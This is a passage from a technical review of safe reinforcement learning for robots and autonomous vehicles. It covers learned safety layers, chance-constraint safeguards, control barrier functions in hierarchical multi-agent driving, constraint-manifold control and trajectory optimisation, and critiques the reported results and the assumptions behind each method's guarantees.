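λ = (gᵀμ + c − C) / gᵀg

The numerator is how far the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero. The layer recalculates λ at every step, whereas the multiplier used in training adjusts over many episodes.

For example, suppose the agent proposes an action of 1 when the signal is 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the limit is 1. The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit. The multiplier is 0.3 / 0.5² = 1.2, and the corrected action is 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. This lowers the predicted signal to the limit, 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

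When an action has several parts, the layer changes only those that affect the signal. For example, a robot may propose to move diagonally towards a wall with action (1, 1), where only the first part brings it closer. The layer changes the action to (0.4, 1), so the robot approaches more slowly but moves along the wall as fast as before.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as input. It also produced safe actions, but the layer had to search for each correction by gradient descent. This was slow and numerically unstable, and required a separate weight for each constraint. With the linear prediction, the correction takes three lines of code.

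### A clean record in four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks. In the first, a ball follows a moving target inside a box, in one or three dimensions. In the second, a spaceship flies to a target between walls, in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The agent sets the ball's velocity directly but controls the spaceship only through its thrust. An episode ends when either crosses a boundary. The researchers set the layer's limits slightly inside the real ones, so corrections began 0.1 from the edge of a box one unit wide, or 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of the same width.

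Agents with the layer had no violations in ten training runs on each task. The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for coming near a boundary, using six widths for the penalty zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and no width was consistently best across tasks. The layer also helped the agents learn. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls before they could find the reward.

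The researchers counted violations only in evaluation episodes, which they ran between training episodes, so the zero excludes any violations in the training episodes themselves. It also excludes the 1,000 random episodes used to train the prediction network, each of which ended at a time limit or a violation. The researchers argue that a real plant would have a cautious backup controller that takes over before any damage occurs. Without such a backup or suitable logs, a builder has to accept some violations before the layer can work, as with the random warm-up steps in ITES.

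Exploration noise has to be added before the action is corrected. In the worked example, adding 0.1 to the corrected action would raise the signal to 1.05, which is over the limit.

### When the prediction is wrong

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated sensitivity. If the true sensitivity in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the corrected action of 0.4 takes the signal to 1.08, over the limit. If it is 0.3, the signal reaches only 0.92, and the layer has slowed the robot more than necessary. Setting the layer's limit lower, at 0.9, helps protect against underestimating the sensitivity. The corrected action would then be 0.2, and even a true sensitivity of 0.7 would bring the signal only to 0.94.

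Momentum causes a different error. The printed formula has no term for momentum, so it predicts that an action of zero leaves the signal unchanged. This is reasonable when the agent sets velocity directly, but a spaceship keeps drifting after its engines stop. If drift adds 0.3 to the signal in the example, the signal reaches 1.3 after the corrected action.

Dalal and colleagues rely on the margin to absorb this error, and it was wide enough in their tasks. A heavier or faster machine needs a wider margin. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 0.5 m/s² needs a metre to stop, so a layer that starts correcting half a metre from the wall will be too late, however accurately it predicts the next step. Control barrier functions handle this more systematically by limiting how fast a system may approach the unsafe region.

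A safety layer can perform worse even when its network has a lower average prediction error. Dalal and colleagues found this when they collected training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode instead of choosing a new one at each step. A likely reason is that repeated actions make the data easier to fit but cover fewer of the situations in which the layer has to intervene.

The layer can account for such errors by using its uncertainty about the sensitivity. *Towards Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günneman, 2023) sets out the theory of a layer that uses a distribution of prediction models and can guarantee compliance with a certain probability. Suppose three models estimate the sensitivity in the example at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The corresponding upper limits on the action would be 0.5, 0.4 and about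 0.29, and a cautious layer would use the lowest. This works best if the models make different errors. If they are all trained on data from dry floors, they will probably give similar but wrong estimates on a wet floor.

### Conflicting limits and states with no safe action

The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest, and they had no trouble near corners. But the assumption can fail. Suppose a robot in a right-angled corner proposes the action (1, 1), each part of which moves it towards a different wall, and both walls have the numbers from the worked example. The correct action is (0.4, 0.4), but the formula corrects for only one wall and returns (0.4, 1), so the signal for the other wall rises to 1.3.

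A builder can avoid this by using a standard solver for quadratic programs, which handles all the limits together but takes longer. If there are only a few limits, the layer can instead try each combination of them. The builder can also merge signals, for example by tracking only the distance to the nearest wall. In a rough test on their easiest task, Dalal and colleagues found that merging two signals worked about as well as keeping them separate.

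Sometimes no action meets every limit. Suppose a robot can move only left or right in a narrow gap. The right wall's signal is 0.8, so the action must be at most 0.4. The left wall's signal is 1.3, which means the robot is already too close to it. That signal falls by 0.5 for each unit the robot moves right, so the action must be at least 0.6. If the agent proposes 1, the formula returns 0.4, which leaves the robot too close to the left wall. If it proposes 0, the formula returns 0.6, which takes the robot too close to the right wall. Neither output shows that the formula has failed.

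The motors may also be too weak to make the correction. If the signal in the original example is 1.6, the formula gives an action of −1.2. A motor whose strongest reverse action is −1 can only bring the signal down to 1.1. A builder should check every corrected action against all limits, including those of the motors, and decide in advance what happens if the check fails. The robot could take the action predicted to exceed the limits least or hand over to a backup controller. Braking is a reasonable default for a wheeled robot but not for a drone.

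### A safety layer below subgoals

In a hierarchical agent, a layer that corrects unsafe actions fits naturally between the lower level and the motors. Schmoeller da Roza, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) built such an agent in *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Gorbov and colleagues call it Safe HIRO. According to the paper's abstract, the agent retained its performance in simulated navigation better than a constrained flat agent while keeping the robot in a safe region. The abstract gives no violation counts or rewards, so it does not show how large the advantage was.

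A plausible reason for the result is that subgoals can steer the robot around obstacles. When a flat agent heads straight for a goal behind a wall, the safety layer cancels every forward movement, so the robot stays safe but gets stuck. In a hierarchical agent, the upper level can set a subgoal to one side of the wall, so that the lower level proposes actions that need little correction.

However, the upper level has to learn to do this. Gorbov and colleagues list Safe HIRO as a method that does not generate safe subgoals, so its upper level may still place a subgoal behind a wall. A blocked robot earns less task reward, which gives the upper level some feedback, but the upper level cannot tell from that reward whether the path was blocked or just slow. A builder could separate the two cases by adding up the corrections made during each subgoal and subtracting a multiple of the total from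 the upper level's reward.

The lower level can have a similar problem. In the worked example, every proposal above 0.4 results in the same executed action and the same reward, so the agent has no reason to propose 0.5 rather than 1. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would give it a reason. The penalty may not always be needed, since Dalal and colleagues' recordings of the spaceship in the corridor show fewer corrections as training went on. The penalty is more useful if the builder plans to remove the layer later.

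Correction can also interfere with the relabelling that Nachum and colleagues use in HIRO, the algorithm that Safe HIRO is named after. If the lower level proposed an action of 1 but the record contains the corrected action of 0.4, the search for a subgoal that fits the record may select a nearer one that the upper level never set. To avoid this, the builder can store both actions and use the proposed one for relabelling.

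In a follow-up, *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann (2023) separate planning from control and optimize the constraint in the lower level. The abstract reports that this agent maintained its performance within the safety constraints, even in simulated scenarios where a flat agent's performance fell when it prioritized safety. The planner then only has to handle the task, but leaving safety to the lower level may make the agent less safe, since ITES had a substantially higher safety cost in the corridor without its upper-level safety terms. However, ITES does not block any actions, so a lower level with a safety layer might do better.

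### The need for a graded signal

Gorbov and colleagues left Safe HIRO out of their main experiments. They argue that its safety layer needs a differentiable cost function, while the cost in their mazes is 1 in the wall zone and 0 everywhere else.

If the cost is 0 everywhere outside the wall zone, a robot one metre from the zone records a 0 whatever it does. The prediction network then learns a sensitivity close to zero, and the layer lets the robot continue until it is about to enter the zone or is already inside. The layer needs a signal that changes gradually as the robot approaches, such as the distance to the wall. The version described by Dalal and colleagues learns from the changes it observes, so the designer does not have to differentiate the cost.

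This is a minor problem for a robot with a range sensor, which already measures distances, but a more serious one for the corridor robot, which has no such sensor. Its builder would have to calculate the robot's distance to the walls from a map.

Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES and Safe HIRO on CarRun, a task in which a simulated car drives straight between two boundaries as fast as a speed limit allows. In the version with a graded cost, ITES earned a reward of 750.1 with a safety score of −228.7, and Safe HIRO earned 216 with −480. A lower safety score is better, and it can be negative because it depends on the car's speed and its distance from the boundaries. In the version with a cost of only 0 or 1, Safe HIRO could not train.

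The safety scores do not show that Safe HIRO had fewer violations than ITES. Gorbov and colleagues state that ITES never entered the dangerous zone, so Safe HIRO could not have entered it less often. They attribute Safe HIRO's better score to the extra distance information in its cost signal, but the score may simply mean that Safe HIRO drove more slowly or stayed closer to the middle, which would also fit its lower reward. They report no spread for either method, and the ITES results are identical to one decimal place in both versions of the task, which would be surprising if they came from separate training runs. The task also gives an upper level little to do, since the car only has to drive straight.

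### Limiting the probability of future danger

A learned estimate of future danger can provide a graded signal even when the cost is only 0 or 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses such an estimate in a method called ACS. "Hierarchical" here refers to a policy with a correction layer below it. ACS is a flat agent because it has no subgoals or options, but its correction layer could also sit below a lower-level policy that follows subgoals.

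One network estimates V, the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state at some point if it continues with its current policy. Another estimates A, the amount by which a proposed action would change that probability. The designer sets a tolerance α, and the layer permits an action only if

A ≤ F(α − V)

where F is a concave function that never exceeds its input. The simplest choice is F(q) = q. With the tolerance of 0.2 that Chen and colleagues use, a robot with V = 0.05 may take an action that raises the probability of danger by up to 0.15. If V is 0.5, the action must lower it by at least 0.3. The robot can therefore take some risks when it is safe but must recover when it is not. Because V looks ahead over many steps, it can also reflect momentum, which the linear prediction misses.

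Under this condition, no simple formula gives the closest safe action. ACS starts with an action from a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier, then adjusts that action repeatedly until it meets the condition. Both networks learn from the robot's own failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee failure-free training without a model of how the system moves.

ACS was tested on a four-legged robot with a speed limit and on three reaching tasks for robot arms. The table shows the cost rate after training in three of these tasks.

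| Task | PPO | PPO with a multiplier | Safety layer | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run within a speed limit | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Reach a button past an obstacle | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.0032 |
| Reach a fruit with a natural posture | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

In the posture task, which uses a humanoid with 53 joints, the safety layer had twice the cost rate of plain PPO. Chen and colleagues say that such layers fail when the cost function is complex. The layer's linear, one-step prediction works better for a ball in a box than for an arm with many joints. ACS had the lowest cost rate in the two reaching tasks, but another method, CSC, had a lower rate in the running task, at 0.002. In the remaining task, picking a fruit past a moving obstacle, ACS had a cost rate of 0.007, against 0.47 for PPO, but its return was about half as good.

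ACS also takes more computing. Chen and colleagues introduce a measure that multiplies cost by computing time, and ACS did no better on it than the safety layer in any task, even though its cost rates were much lower.

A stricter tolerance did not always help. In the button task, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the cost rate only from 0.0032 to 0.0028, while the return fell from −138 to −196. The stricter setting presumably blocked many harmless actions, and the remaining violations may have come from errors in the two networks.

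Chen and colleagues claim nearly zero violations during training, but they support this with learning curves and give no totals. The cost rates in the table come from 20 episodes after training.

The researchers also tested trained agents on physical robots for 50 episodes per task. CSC resamples actions until a learned model accepts one, and USL corrects unsafe actions by gradient descent.

| Method | Picking: success | Picking: collisions per episode | Reaching: success | Reaching: collisions per episode |
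|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 86% | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
| CSC | 42% | 1.74 | 44% | 0.62 |
| USL | 56% | 0.88 | 52% | 0.48 |
| ACS | 62% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.28 |

On the picking task, ACS had 93% fewer collisions than PPO, but it also succeeded less often. It still averaged about one collision every four episodes, which is far too many when the moving obstacle stands for a person. The reduction in collisions is a stronger result than the paper's claim of a 30% higher success rate, which holds at best against CSC. Against USL, ACS succeeded in three more episodes on one task and one fewer on the other.

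### When to use correction and what to log

Action correction suits machines that can avoid danger within a few steps and have a sensor that detects it in advance. It is especially useful when the agent has to learn on physical hardware and a backup controller or good logs already exist. It works poorly for dangers that build up slowly, such as a battery that drains on the way out and leaves too little charge to return. It also provides no way to judge when a small violation is worth accepting. If the corridor robot is allowed 25 unsafe steps to get round the bends, a layer that blocks all of them could prevent it from reaching its destination.

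A safety layer can fail without causing a violation, for example by blocking the robot for most of an episode. The builder should therefore record what the layer does as well as the final cost.

| Log | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each correction | Stays large late in training | The agent depends on the layer |
| Actual minus predicted signal | Exceeds the safety margin | The model underestimates the danger or misses momentum |
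| Number of limits that need a correction at once | More than one | The single-limit formula no longer applies |
| Steps with no permitted action | Any at all | The layer acts too late, or the limits conflict |
| Total correction during each subgoal | High for a few subgoals | The upper level sets targets behind obstacles |

Logging the size of the correction takes little extra computation because the layer has already calculated λ. Dalal and colleagues used this size to colour the ball and the spaceship in their videos, with red for strong corrections. The size is λ‖g‖, which is 0.6 in the worked example. It is easier to compare between states than λ alone because it is in the same units as the action.

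Prediction error should be recorded separately for steps near the limit. Suppose the prediction is off by 0.01 on 95% of steps and is 0.2 too low on the 5% near a wall. The average error is only about 0.02, well within a margin of 0.1, but the layer will fail near the wall, where the robot needs it. The log should also show whether the layer had changed the action before each violation. If the action was unchanged, the model failed to predict the violation; otherwise, the correction was too small or came too late.

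## Placing a controller with a safety guarantee below a learned planner

A learned safety layer can block only the dangers it has learned to predict, and an agent may never see enough rare accidents to learn from them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua therefore keep the most important constraints out of the learning process in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016). Their car learns what to aim for, such as a lane and a speed, while a planner with no learned parts works out how to get there without a collision. Later hierarchical agents use other controllers below the learned planner, some of which come with a mathematical proof of safety, but the proofs hold only under conditions that robots, even simulated ones, do not always meet.

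### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

Suppose a car is learning to overtake. An attempt without an accident earns a reward R between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected reward by about pr. Unless r is at least about 1/p, this loss is small compared with the reward the car can gain by driving recklessly, so the learned policy may be reckless despite the accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want p to be around one in a billion, so r would have to be at least about a billion.

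A penalty that large makes the reward extremely noisy. The variance of R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of R², and the average of R is at most pr + 1 − p in size, so

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With r = 1/p, the first term is 1/p and the second is just under 4. The variance is therefore about a billion and the standard deviation about 32,000, in a task where the rewards of ordinary attempts differ by at most 2. Estimating the average reward to within about 0.1 would take around 100 billion attempts. A common way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward, but the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

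The argument assumes that reckless driving gains about one unit of reward. If it gains only 0.01, a penalty of 0.01/p is enough, and the variance falls by a factor of 10,000. The argument also assumes that the car gets feedback about danger only from accidents. A penalty for driving too close to other vehicles would provide feedback far more often. Finally, it assumes that dangerous situations occur as rarely in training as on the road, although they could be simulated more often and the averages corrected for this.

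The problem is also much smaller while accidents are still common. Estimating an accident rate to within 10% of its value takes about 10,000 attempts if the rate is 1%, and 100 billion if it is one in a billion. Replacing the penalty with a budget and a Lagrange multiplier would not change this, because the algorithm would still have to estimate the rate. The argument is therefore strong for fatal crashes but hardly applies to the corridor robot, which enters the wall zone in many episodes.

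### Learned aims and an unlearned planner

The learned policy in this design chooses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle indicating whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path. The planner converts these choices into a cost for each possible trajectory, then looks for the lowest-cost trajectory that meets the hard constraints. For example, the car must stay on the road and must not come close to the predicted position of another vehicle at nearly the same time.

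The learned policy is itself a hierarchy of options. An episode of a double merge, where vehicles arrive from both sides and some have to cross over, lasts about 250 steps. Once the policy has decided to change lanes, it can learn how to treat the other vehicles from stretches of only 20 to 30 steps, which reduces the variance. The policy starts by imitating human drivers and then improves in a simulator, where two groups of cars take turns learning. The paper describes the result as a demonstration. It used proprietary software and wasn't compared with other methods, so the paper gives no evidence of how many collisions the design prevents.

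The constraints are also only as reliable as the planner's predictions of other traffic, and its trajectories cover only one second. A car at 16 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. Unless the constraints also account for braking distance, the car could follow a collision-free plan for one second and then be unable to avoid a crash.

### Slowing down before a wall

A control barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach danger, so that it begins to slow down well before it reaches the edge of the safe region. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Let x be its distance from the wall and v its speed towards it. The barrier function is

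b = x − 0.5

which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the margin. As the robot approaches, b falls at the rate v. The barrier condition allows b to fall no faster than αb, where α is a gain that the designer chooses, so

v ≤ α(x − 0.5)

With a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 1.0 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 m away, and not at all when it is 0.5 m away. If it always drives at the highest permitted speed, b shrinks as b(0)e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. Starting at 1.5 m, the robot would be 0.55 m from the wall after three seconds.

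*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues) gives a general version, which replaces αb with any increasing function of b that is zero at b = 0. It requires the state s to change at a rate f(s) + g(s)a, where a is the action. By a theorem from control research, a sufficiently smooth controller that always meets the condition keeps the system in the safe region if it starts there. The controller chooses each action by solving a quadratic program, which finds the action that meets the condition and minimizes some quadratic measure, such as the squared distance from a proposed action.

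The theorem applies to continuous time, but a digital controller holds each action for a short interval. Suppose the gain is 5 per second and the controller updates every 0.25 seconds. At 1.5 m from the wall, the permitted speed is 5 m/s. At that speed, the robot travels 1.25 m before the next update and ends up 0.25 m from the wall, halfway into the margin, which violates the constraint. Only then does the condition require it to back away, at 1.25 m/s or more. If it had started more than 2.5 m away, at the speed permitted there, it would have hit the wall before the update.

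Each step of length Δt at the highest permitted speed multiplies b by 1 − αΔt, so this robot is safe only if αΔt is at most 1. With steps of 0.25 seconds, the gain α can be at most 4 per second. If the controller also uses a position that is one step old, the limit drops to 1 per second for a robot that starts from rest. A lower gain tolerates more delay but makes the robot slower near the wall.

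Momentum makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the motors control acceleration instead of speed. With a gain of 1, the robot's speed is below its limit by b − v, and the designer can apply the same rule to this quantity, so that it does not shrink too fast either. The resulting limit on acceleration towards the wall is

acceleration ≤ b − 2v

At 1.5 m from the wall and 0.8 m/s, the condition requires the robot to brake at 0.6 m/s² or more. If its brakes can manage only 0.5 m/s², no action meets the condition and the quadratic program has no solution. Yet the robot could still stop safely, since it needs only 0.64 m and the margin is a metre away. The designer could avoid this problem by subtracting the braking distance from b.

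### Driving skills with built-in barriers

HMARL-CBF (Ahmad et al., NeurIPS 2025) puts such a controller inside a multi-agent hierarchy, in which every vehicle has an upper and a lower level. The upper level chooses one of five skills, each an option with a time limit: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lanes left, or change lanes right. The lower level solves a quadratic program at every step, with barrier conditions for other vehicles, obstacles and the road edge.

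The lower level learns the settings of this program, such as the gains and the weights on different aims. Reaching the skill's target speed or heading is a soft constraint, so the vehicle can miss the target when safety requires it. Learning never removes the barrier conditions, so they apply from the first training step.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 15 to 40 vehicles in each scene. The table shows the share of vehicles that reached their destination after training. The last four columns show versions of the method, each with one part changed, and "best rival" is the most successful of the four competing methods in the main comparison.

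| Scene | Full method | Best rival | Random skills | Road-edge barriers off half the time | Fixed program settings | No barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 48% | 94% | 91% | 52% | 0% |
| Intersection | 97% | 73% | 86% | 80% | 0% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 85% | 68% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 11% | 91% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

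HMARL-CBF's success rate is almost 100% from the start of training, which a method that had to learn from its own crashes could not achieve. It also trained for only 300,000 iterations, while the other methods in the training curves trained for a million. In the bottleneck scene, Ahmad and colleagues tried to make other methods safer by multiplying their safety penalties by 5 and 10. The success rate of CoPo, the strongest of them, fell from 75% to 72% and then 66%, while others rose and fell with no clear pattern. Crashes are common in these scenes, so this doesn't test the argument about rare accidents, but it does suggest that increasing penalties is not a reliable way to make a method safer.

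The success rate counts a vehicle as failed if it crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time. The results do not separate these outcomes, so the success rate does not show how many vehicles collided. Even if few failures are crashes, a small rate per vehicle adds up when there are many vehicles. At the intersection, 3% of vehicles failed. If failures were independent, about 60% of episodes with 30 vehicles would have at least one failure.

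Without separate counts of crashes and stuck vehicles, the changed versions are also hard to interpret. If the barriers work as the theorem states, a vehicle that picks its skills at random should be slow or get stuck, but it should not crash. The same is true of the version with fixed settings, which kept its barriers and still failed completely in four scenes. It is unclear whether these vehicles got stuck or the guarantee failed.

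At least one test produced violations. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 m to 3.25 m without retraining, success at the intersection fell to 90%. They report that some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes and others hit the road boundary, even though a barrier condition covered the boundary. A likely cause is that the controller uses a simplified model of a car, while the simulator's physics engine determines how the car moves. The theorem also holds only while the vehicle meets the barrier conditions, and the paper describes no fallback for when no action can meet them.

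### Subgoals above a controller that never learns

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, replace the quadratic program with a direct calculation. In their method, HMM, the upper level gives each robot a subgoal every eight steps. A simple fixed controller steers the robot toward the subgoal, and a second calculation removes the part of the controller's action that would break a constraint. The lower level does not learn, so a subgoal's effect stays the same throughout training, and the upper level does not need to relabel old experience as the method of Nachum and colleagues does.

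The safety calculation treats the remaining clearance as a store that the robot uses up as it approaches an obstacle. For the robot at the wall, the clearance is μ = x − 0.5. The controller lets μ change only at the rate

α(μ) × u

where u is an extra control input of limited size and α(μ) is zero when μ is zero. The robot's movement must match this change, so it can approach the wall only as fast as the controller lets μ fall. With no clearance left, μ can't fall and the robot can't approach. If α(μ) = μ and u is at most 1 per second in size, the approach speed is at most x − 0.5, the same limit as the barrier with a gain of 1.

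A constraint manifold is the set of states and clearances that match in this way. The controller uses a matrix formula to find the actions that keep the robot on this manifold, and a correction term pulls the robot back after small numerical errors. HMM also widens the safety margin by the braking distance, which is v²/(2a) for closing speed v and deceleration a.

The experiments covered four two-dimensional tasks and two with simulated drones, with three robots in each. A robot counts as safe if it commits no violations during the episode, and as successful if it also reaches its goal. The table compares HMM with two simpler versions that have no upper level. One uses only the fixed controller, which heads straight for the goal, and the other adds the safety calculation to that controller. Each cell gives the share of robots that were safe, then the share that were successful.

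| Task | Fixed controller alone | With safety calculation | HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32.2% / 32.2% | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4% / 59.9% | 98.8% / 71.0% | 99.7% / 71.9% |
| Form a line | 33.3% / 33.1% | 96.9% / 48.2% | 99.7% / 85.8% |
| Reach goals with car-like steering | 61.0% / 59.2% | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
| Drones with simple dynamics | 74.4% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |
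| Drones with realistic dynamics | 74.2% / 74.2% | 98.6% / 94.9% | 99.9% / 99.2% |

The safety calculation prevents most violations but often leaves robots stuck. With car-like steering, it lowers the success rate from 59.2% to 54.7%. Learned subgoals raise the success rate in every task, by as much as 51 percentage points for the simple drones but by only one point on the assigned-goal task.

Subgoals also make the robots safer, reducing the share of unsafe robots on the first task from 2.4% to 0.17%. If the controller's guarantee were complete, no robots would be unsafe even without subgoals. The upper level presumably keeps robots out of crowded situations where the proof's conditions fail.

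Guo and colleagues compared HMM with DGPPO, which learns a barrier function, and with several versions of two methods that penalize violations. In the plots, HMM has higher safe and success rates in all six environments. In the training curves, it stays safe throughout, while the learned methods are unsafe at first. After training with three robots, HMM kept its safe rate close to 100% in tests with up to 21 robots or obstacles.

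In every environment, fewer than 2% of robots had a violation. This is a share of robots rather than episodes. With car-like steering, 1.4% of robots were unsafe, so with three robots per episode, between 1.4% and 4.3% of episodes had at least one violation. Guo and colleagues give four causes:

- The controller acts in discrete steps, while the proof assumes continuous time.
- Each robot considers only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles. In the planar tasks it has five in total, so it can leave some out, and a constraint can start to apply when the robot has already broken it.
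- A robot that controls its movement in two directions can meet at most two active constraints exactly. With three or more, the formula finds only a compromise.
- Robots estimate the state of their neighbours from imperfect observations.

They do not measure how much each cause contributes. The first should shrink with shorter time steps, but the third can occur in any crowded space. The proof may have another gap. The margin depends on closing speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration, but the listed assumptions let a robot observe only positions and velocities.

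HMM's main advantage over a barrier controller is speed. On one graphics processor, it completed about 5.9 training iterations per second, compared with 0.4 for a controller that solves a quadratic program at every step. At those rates, 200,000 iterations would take an estimated 9.4 hours and 136.8 hours, respectively. Guo and colleagues compare the two controllers only on training time, so the experiment doesn't show which is safer.

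### Planning a safe path to every subgoal

HMM suits robots that only have to avoid things. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when a robot has to push or carry objects, because contact forces are hard to include in the model. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a learned upper level works out how to push a box while the lower levels keep the robot away from obstacles.

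The upper level proposes a subgoal for the robot, and a trajectory optimiser plans a series of waypoints that ends as close to it as possible. The path must start at the robot's position, be smooth and stay outside a margin around every obstacle. If the subgoal is inside an obstacle, the path stops short of it. A third component, trained in an empty arena to reach nearby points, then follows the path. The optimiser is part of the upper level's environment, so a standard algorithm with no cost term can train the upper level. The term "safety-embedded MDP" (Markov decision process) in the title refers to this arrangement.

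The table shows results on the pushing tasks of Safety Gym. The baseline is CPO, the only one of the five baselines in the main comparison with a success rate above 11% on any task. Cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

| Task | Yang and colleagues: success | Cost | CPO: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot moved directly | 55% | 0.00 | 11% | 28.00 |
| Point robot | 84% | 0.00 | 77% | 5.04 |
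| Car | 88% | 0.00 | 83% | 14.44 |
| Four-legged robot | 79% | 0.48 | 2% | 9.35 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 57% | 0.00 | 40% | 27.40 |
| Car, more obstacles | 58% | 0.25 | 38% | 41.58 |

All methods had a cost limit of zero. According to Yang and colleagues, this made training unstable for the methods with a Lagrange multiplier, so their low success rates partly reflect this limit. A more informative test replaced the optimiser with a lower level trained by PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost rose from zero to 24.2 for the Point robot and 6.8 for the car, and the reward fell to almost nothing. For the simple robot, the reward more than tripled, but the cost rose to 40.3. Yang and colleagues found that the replacement had never learned to reach even nearby goals safely.

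These low costs apply only to execution, when the optimiser enforces its constraints by adjusting Lagrange multipliers for each path until the path is safe. During training, Yang and colleagues keep the multipliers fixed to save time and encourage exploration. A fixed multiplier only penalises violations, so the optimiser may choose a path that clips an obstacle if it ends much closer to the subgoal. The training curves show some violations. A builder could also adjust the multipliers during training, but each path takes 0.76 seconds to optimise, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 38 cm in that time.

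On a physical robot arm, the method pushed a box to its goal in 8 of 10 layouts and took no unsafe steps in any of the 10. The rival method also took no unsafe steps but never reached the goal. These results show that the method can transfer to hardware, but ten runs are too few to show that it is safe there, because ten runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 26%.

A safe path is of little use if the robot strays from it. Yang and colleagues widen the obstacle margin to allow for this, but they have no proof that the margin is wide enough. Constrained search for waypoints has the same weakness. In *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2022), Xiong and colleagues address it by surrounding each part of the planned route with a boundary that the robot should not cross on its way to the next waypoint.

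The boundaries come from a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a positive number that falls as the robot approaches its waypoint. Because the number only falls, the robot can't reach a state where it is higher than at the start. For a slow robot, the number could be the squared distance to the waypoint. A robot that starts 0.5 m away, where the number is 0.25, would then stay within 0.5 m of the waypoint and avoid a hazard 0.6 m from it. For a robot with momentum, the number must also depend on speed. To continue safely, the robot must be inside the next boundary before it heads for the next waypoint.

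In this method, a neural network learns the Lyapunov function from experience, so the designer doesn't need a model of how the robot moves. The paper's example is a four-legged robot that walks between hazardous zones. However, the boundary is reliable only if the learned function's value decreases at every state the robot may visit, and training can check only a sample of those states. The paper claims "significant safety enhancement", which is weaker than a guarantee but more accurately describes what a learned function can provide.

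### What each guarantee presupposes

The table lists what must be true for each method to keep the robot safe. Some of these conditions are explicit assumptions in the papers, and others follow from how the method works.

| Method | Dynamics | Obstacle positions | Safe start | Solvable optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | The car follows the planned trajectory | Correct predictions for all nearby vehicles | A safe trajectory still exists | The planner finds one every time |
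| HMARL-CBF | The simplified car model is accurate | Known positions and velocities within sensor range | Each constraint holds when it first applies | Some action within the car's limits meets every barrier condition |
| HMM | An accurate model, with each robot's controls affecting only itself | Known positions and velocities of all relevant neighbours | Every robot starts with enough clearance | Few enough active constraints, and motors strong enough for the correction |
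| Yang and colleagues | The robot can follow any smooth path | Static obstacles, with sensor errors smaller than the extra margin | The robot starts outside the margin | The optimiser finds a collision-free path |
| Xiong and colleagues | The learned Lyapunov function is correct wherever the robot goes | Every hazard lies outside the boundaries | The robot starts inside the first boundary | The planner finds waypoints whose boundaries avoid the hazards |

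The corridor robot would have difficulty meeting the conditions on dynamics because its motors drive eight joints, and no simple formula relates motor torque to the body's speed towards a wall. A builder could let a learned gait control the joints and apply the barrier to the commanded walking speed. The guarantee would then hold only if the gait never exceeded that speed. If the body also sways by 10 cm, the margin must be at least 10 cm wider.

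The requirement of a safe start applies again whenever a new obstacle comes into view. If a person steps round a corner 0.4 m in front of a robot with a 0.5 m margin, the robot is in violation before its controller can react. With a gain of 1 per second, the barrier condition makes it retreat at 0.1 m/s or more, but the safety proof no longer applies. The builder can reduce this risk by limiting the robot's speed near blind corners, so that it can always stop within the distance it can see.

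If the optimisation has no solution, a common remedy is to let it violate a barrier condition with a large penalty, so that it always returns an action. This turns a hard constraint into a soft one when the robot is closest to danger. The builder should count each step that violates the condition as a failure of the guarantee, even if the robot doesn't hit anything.

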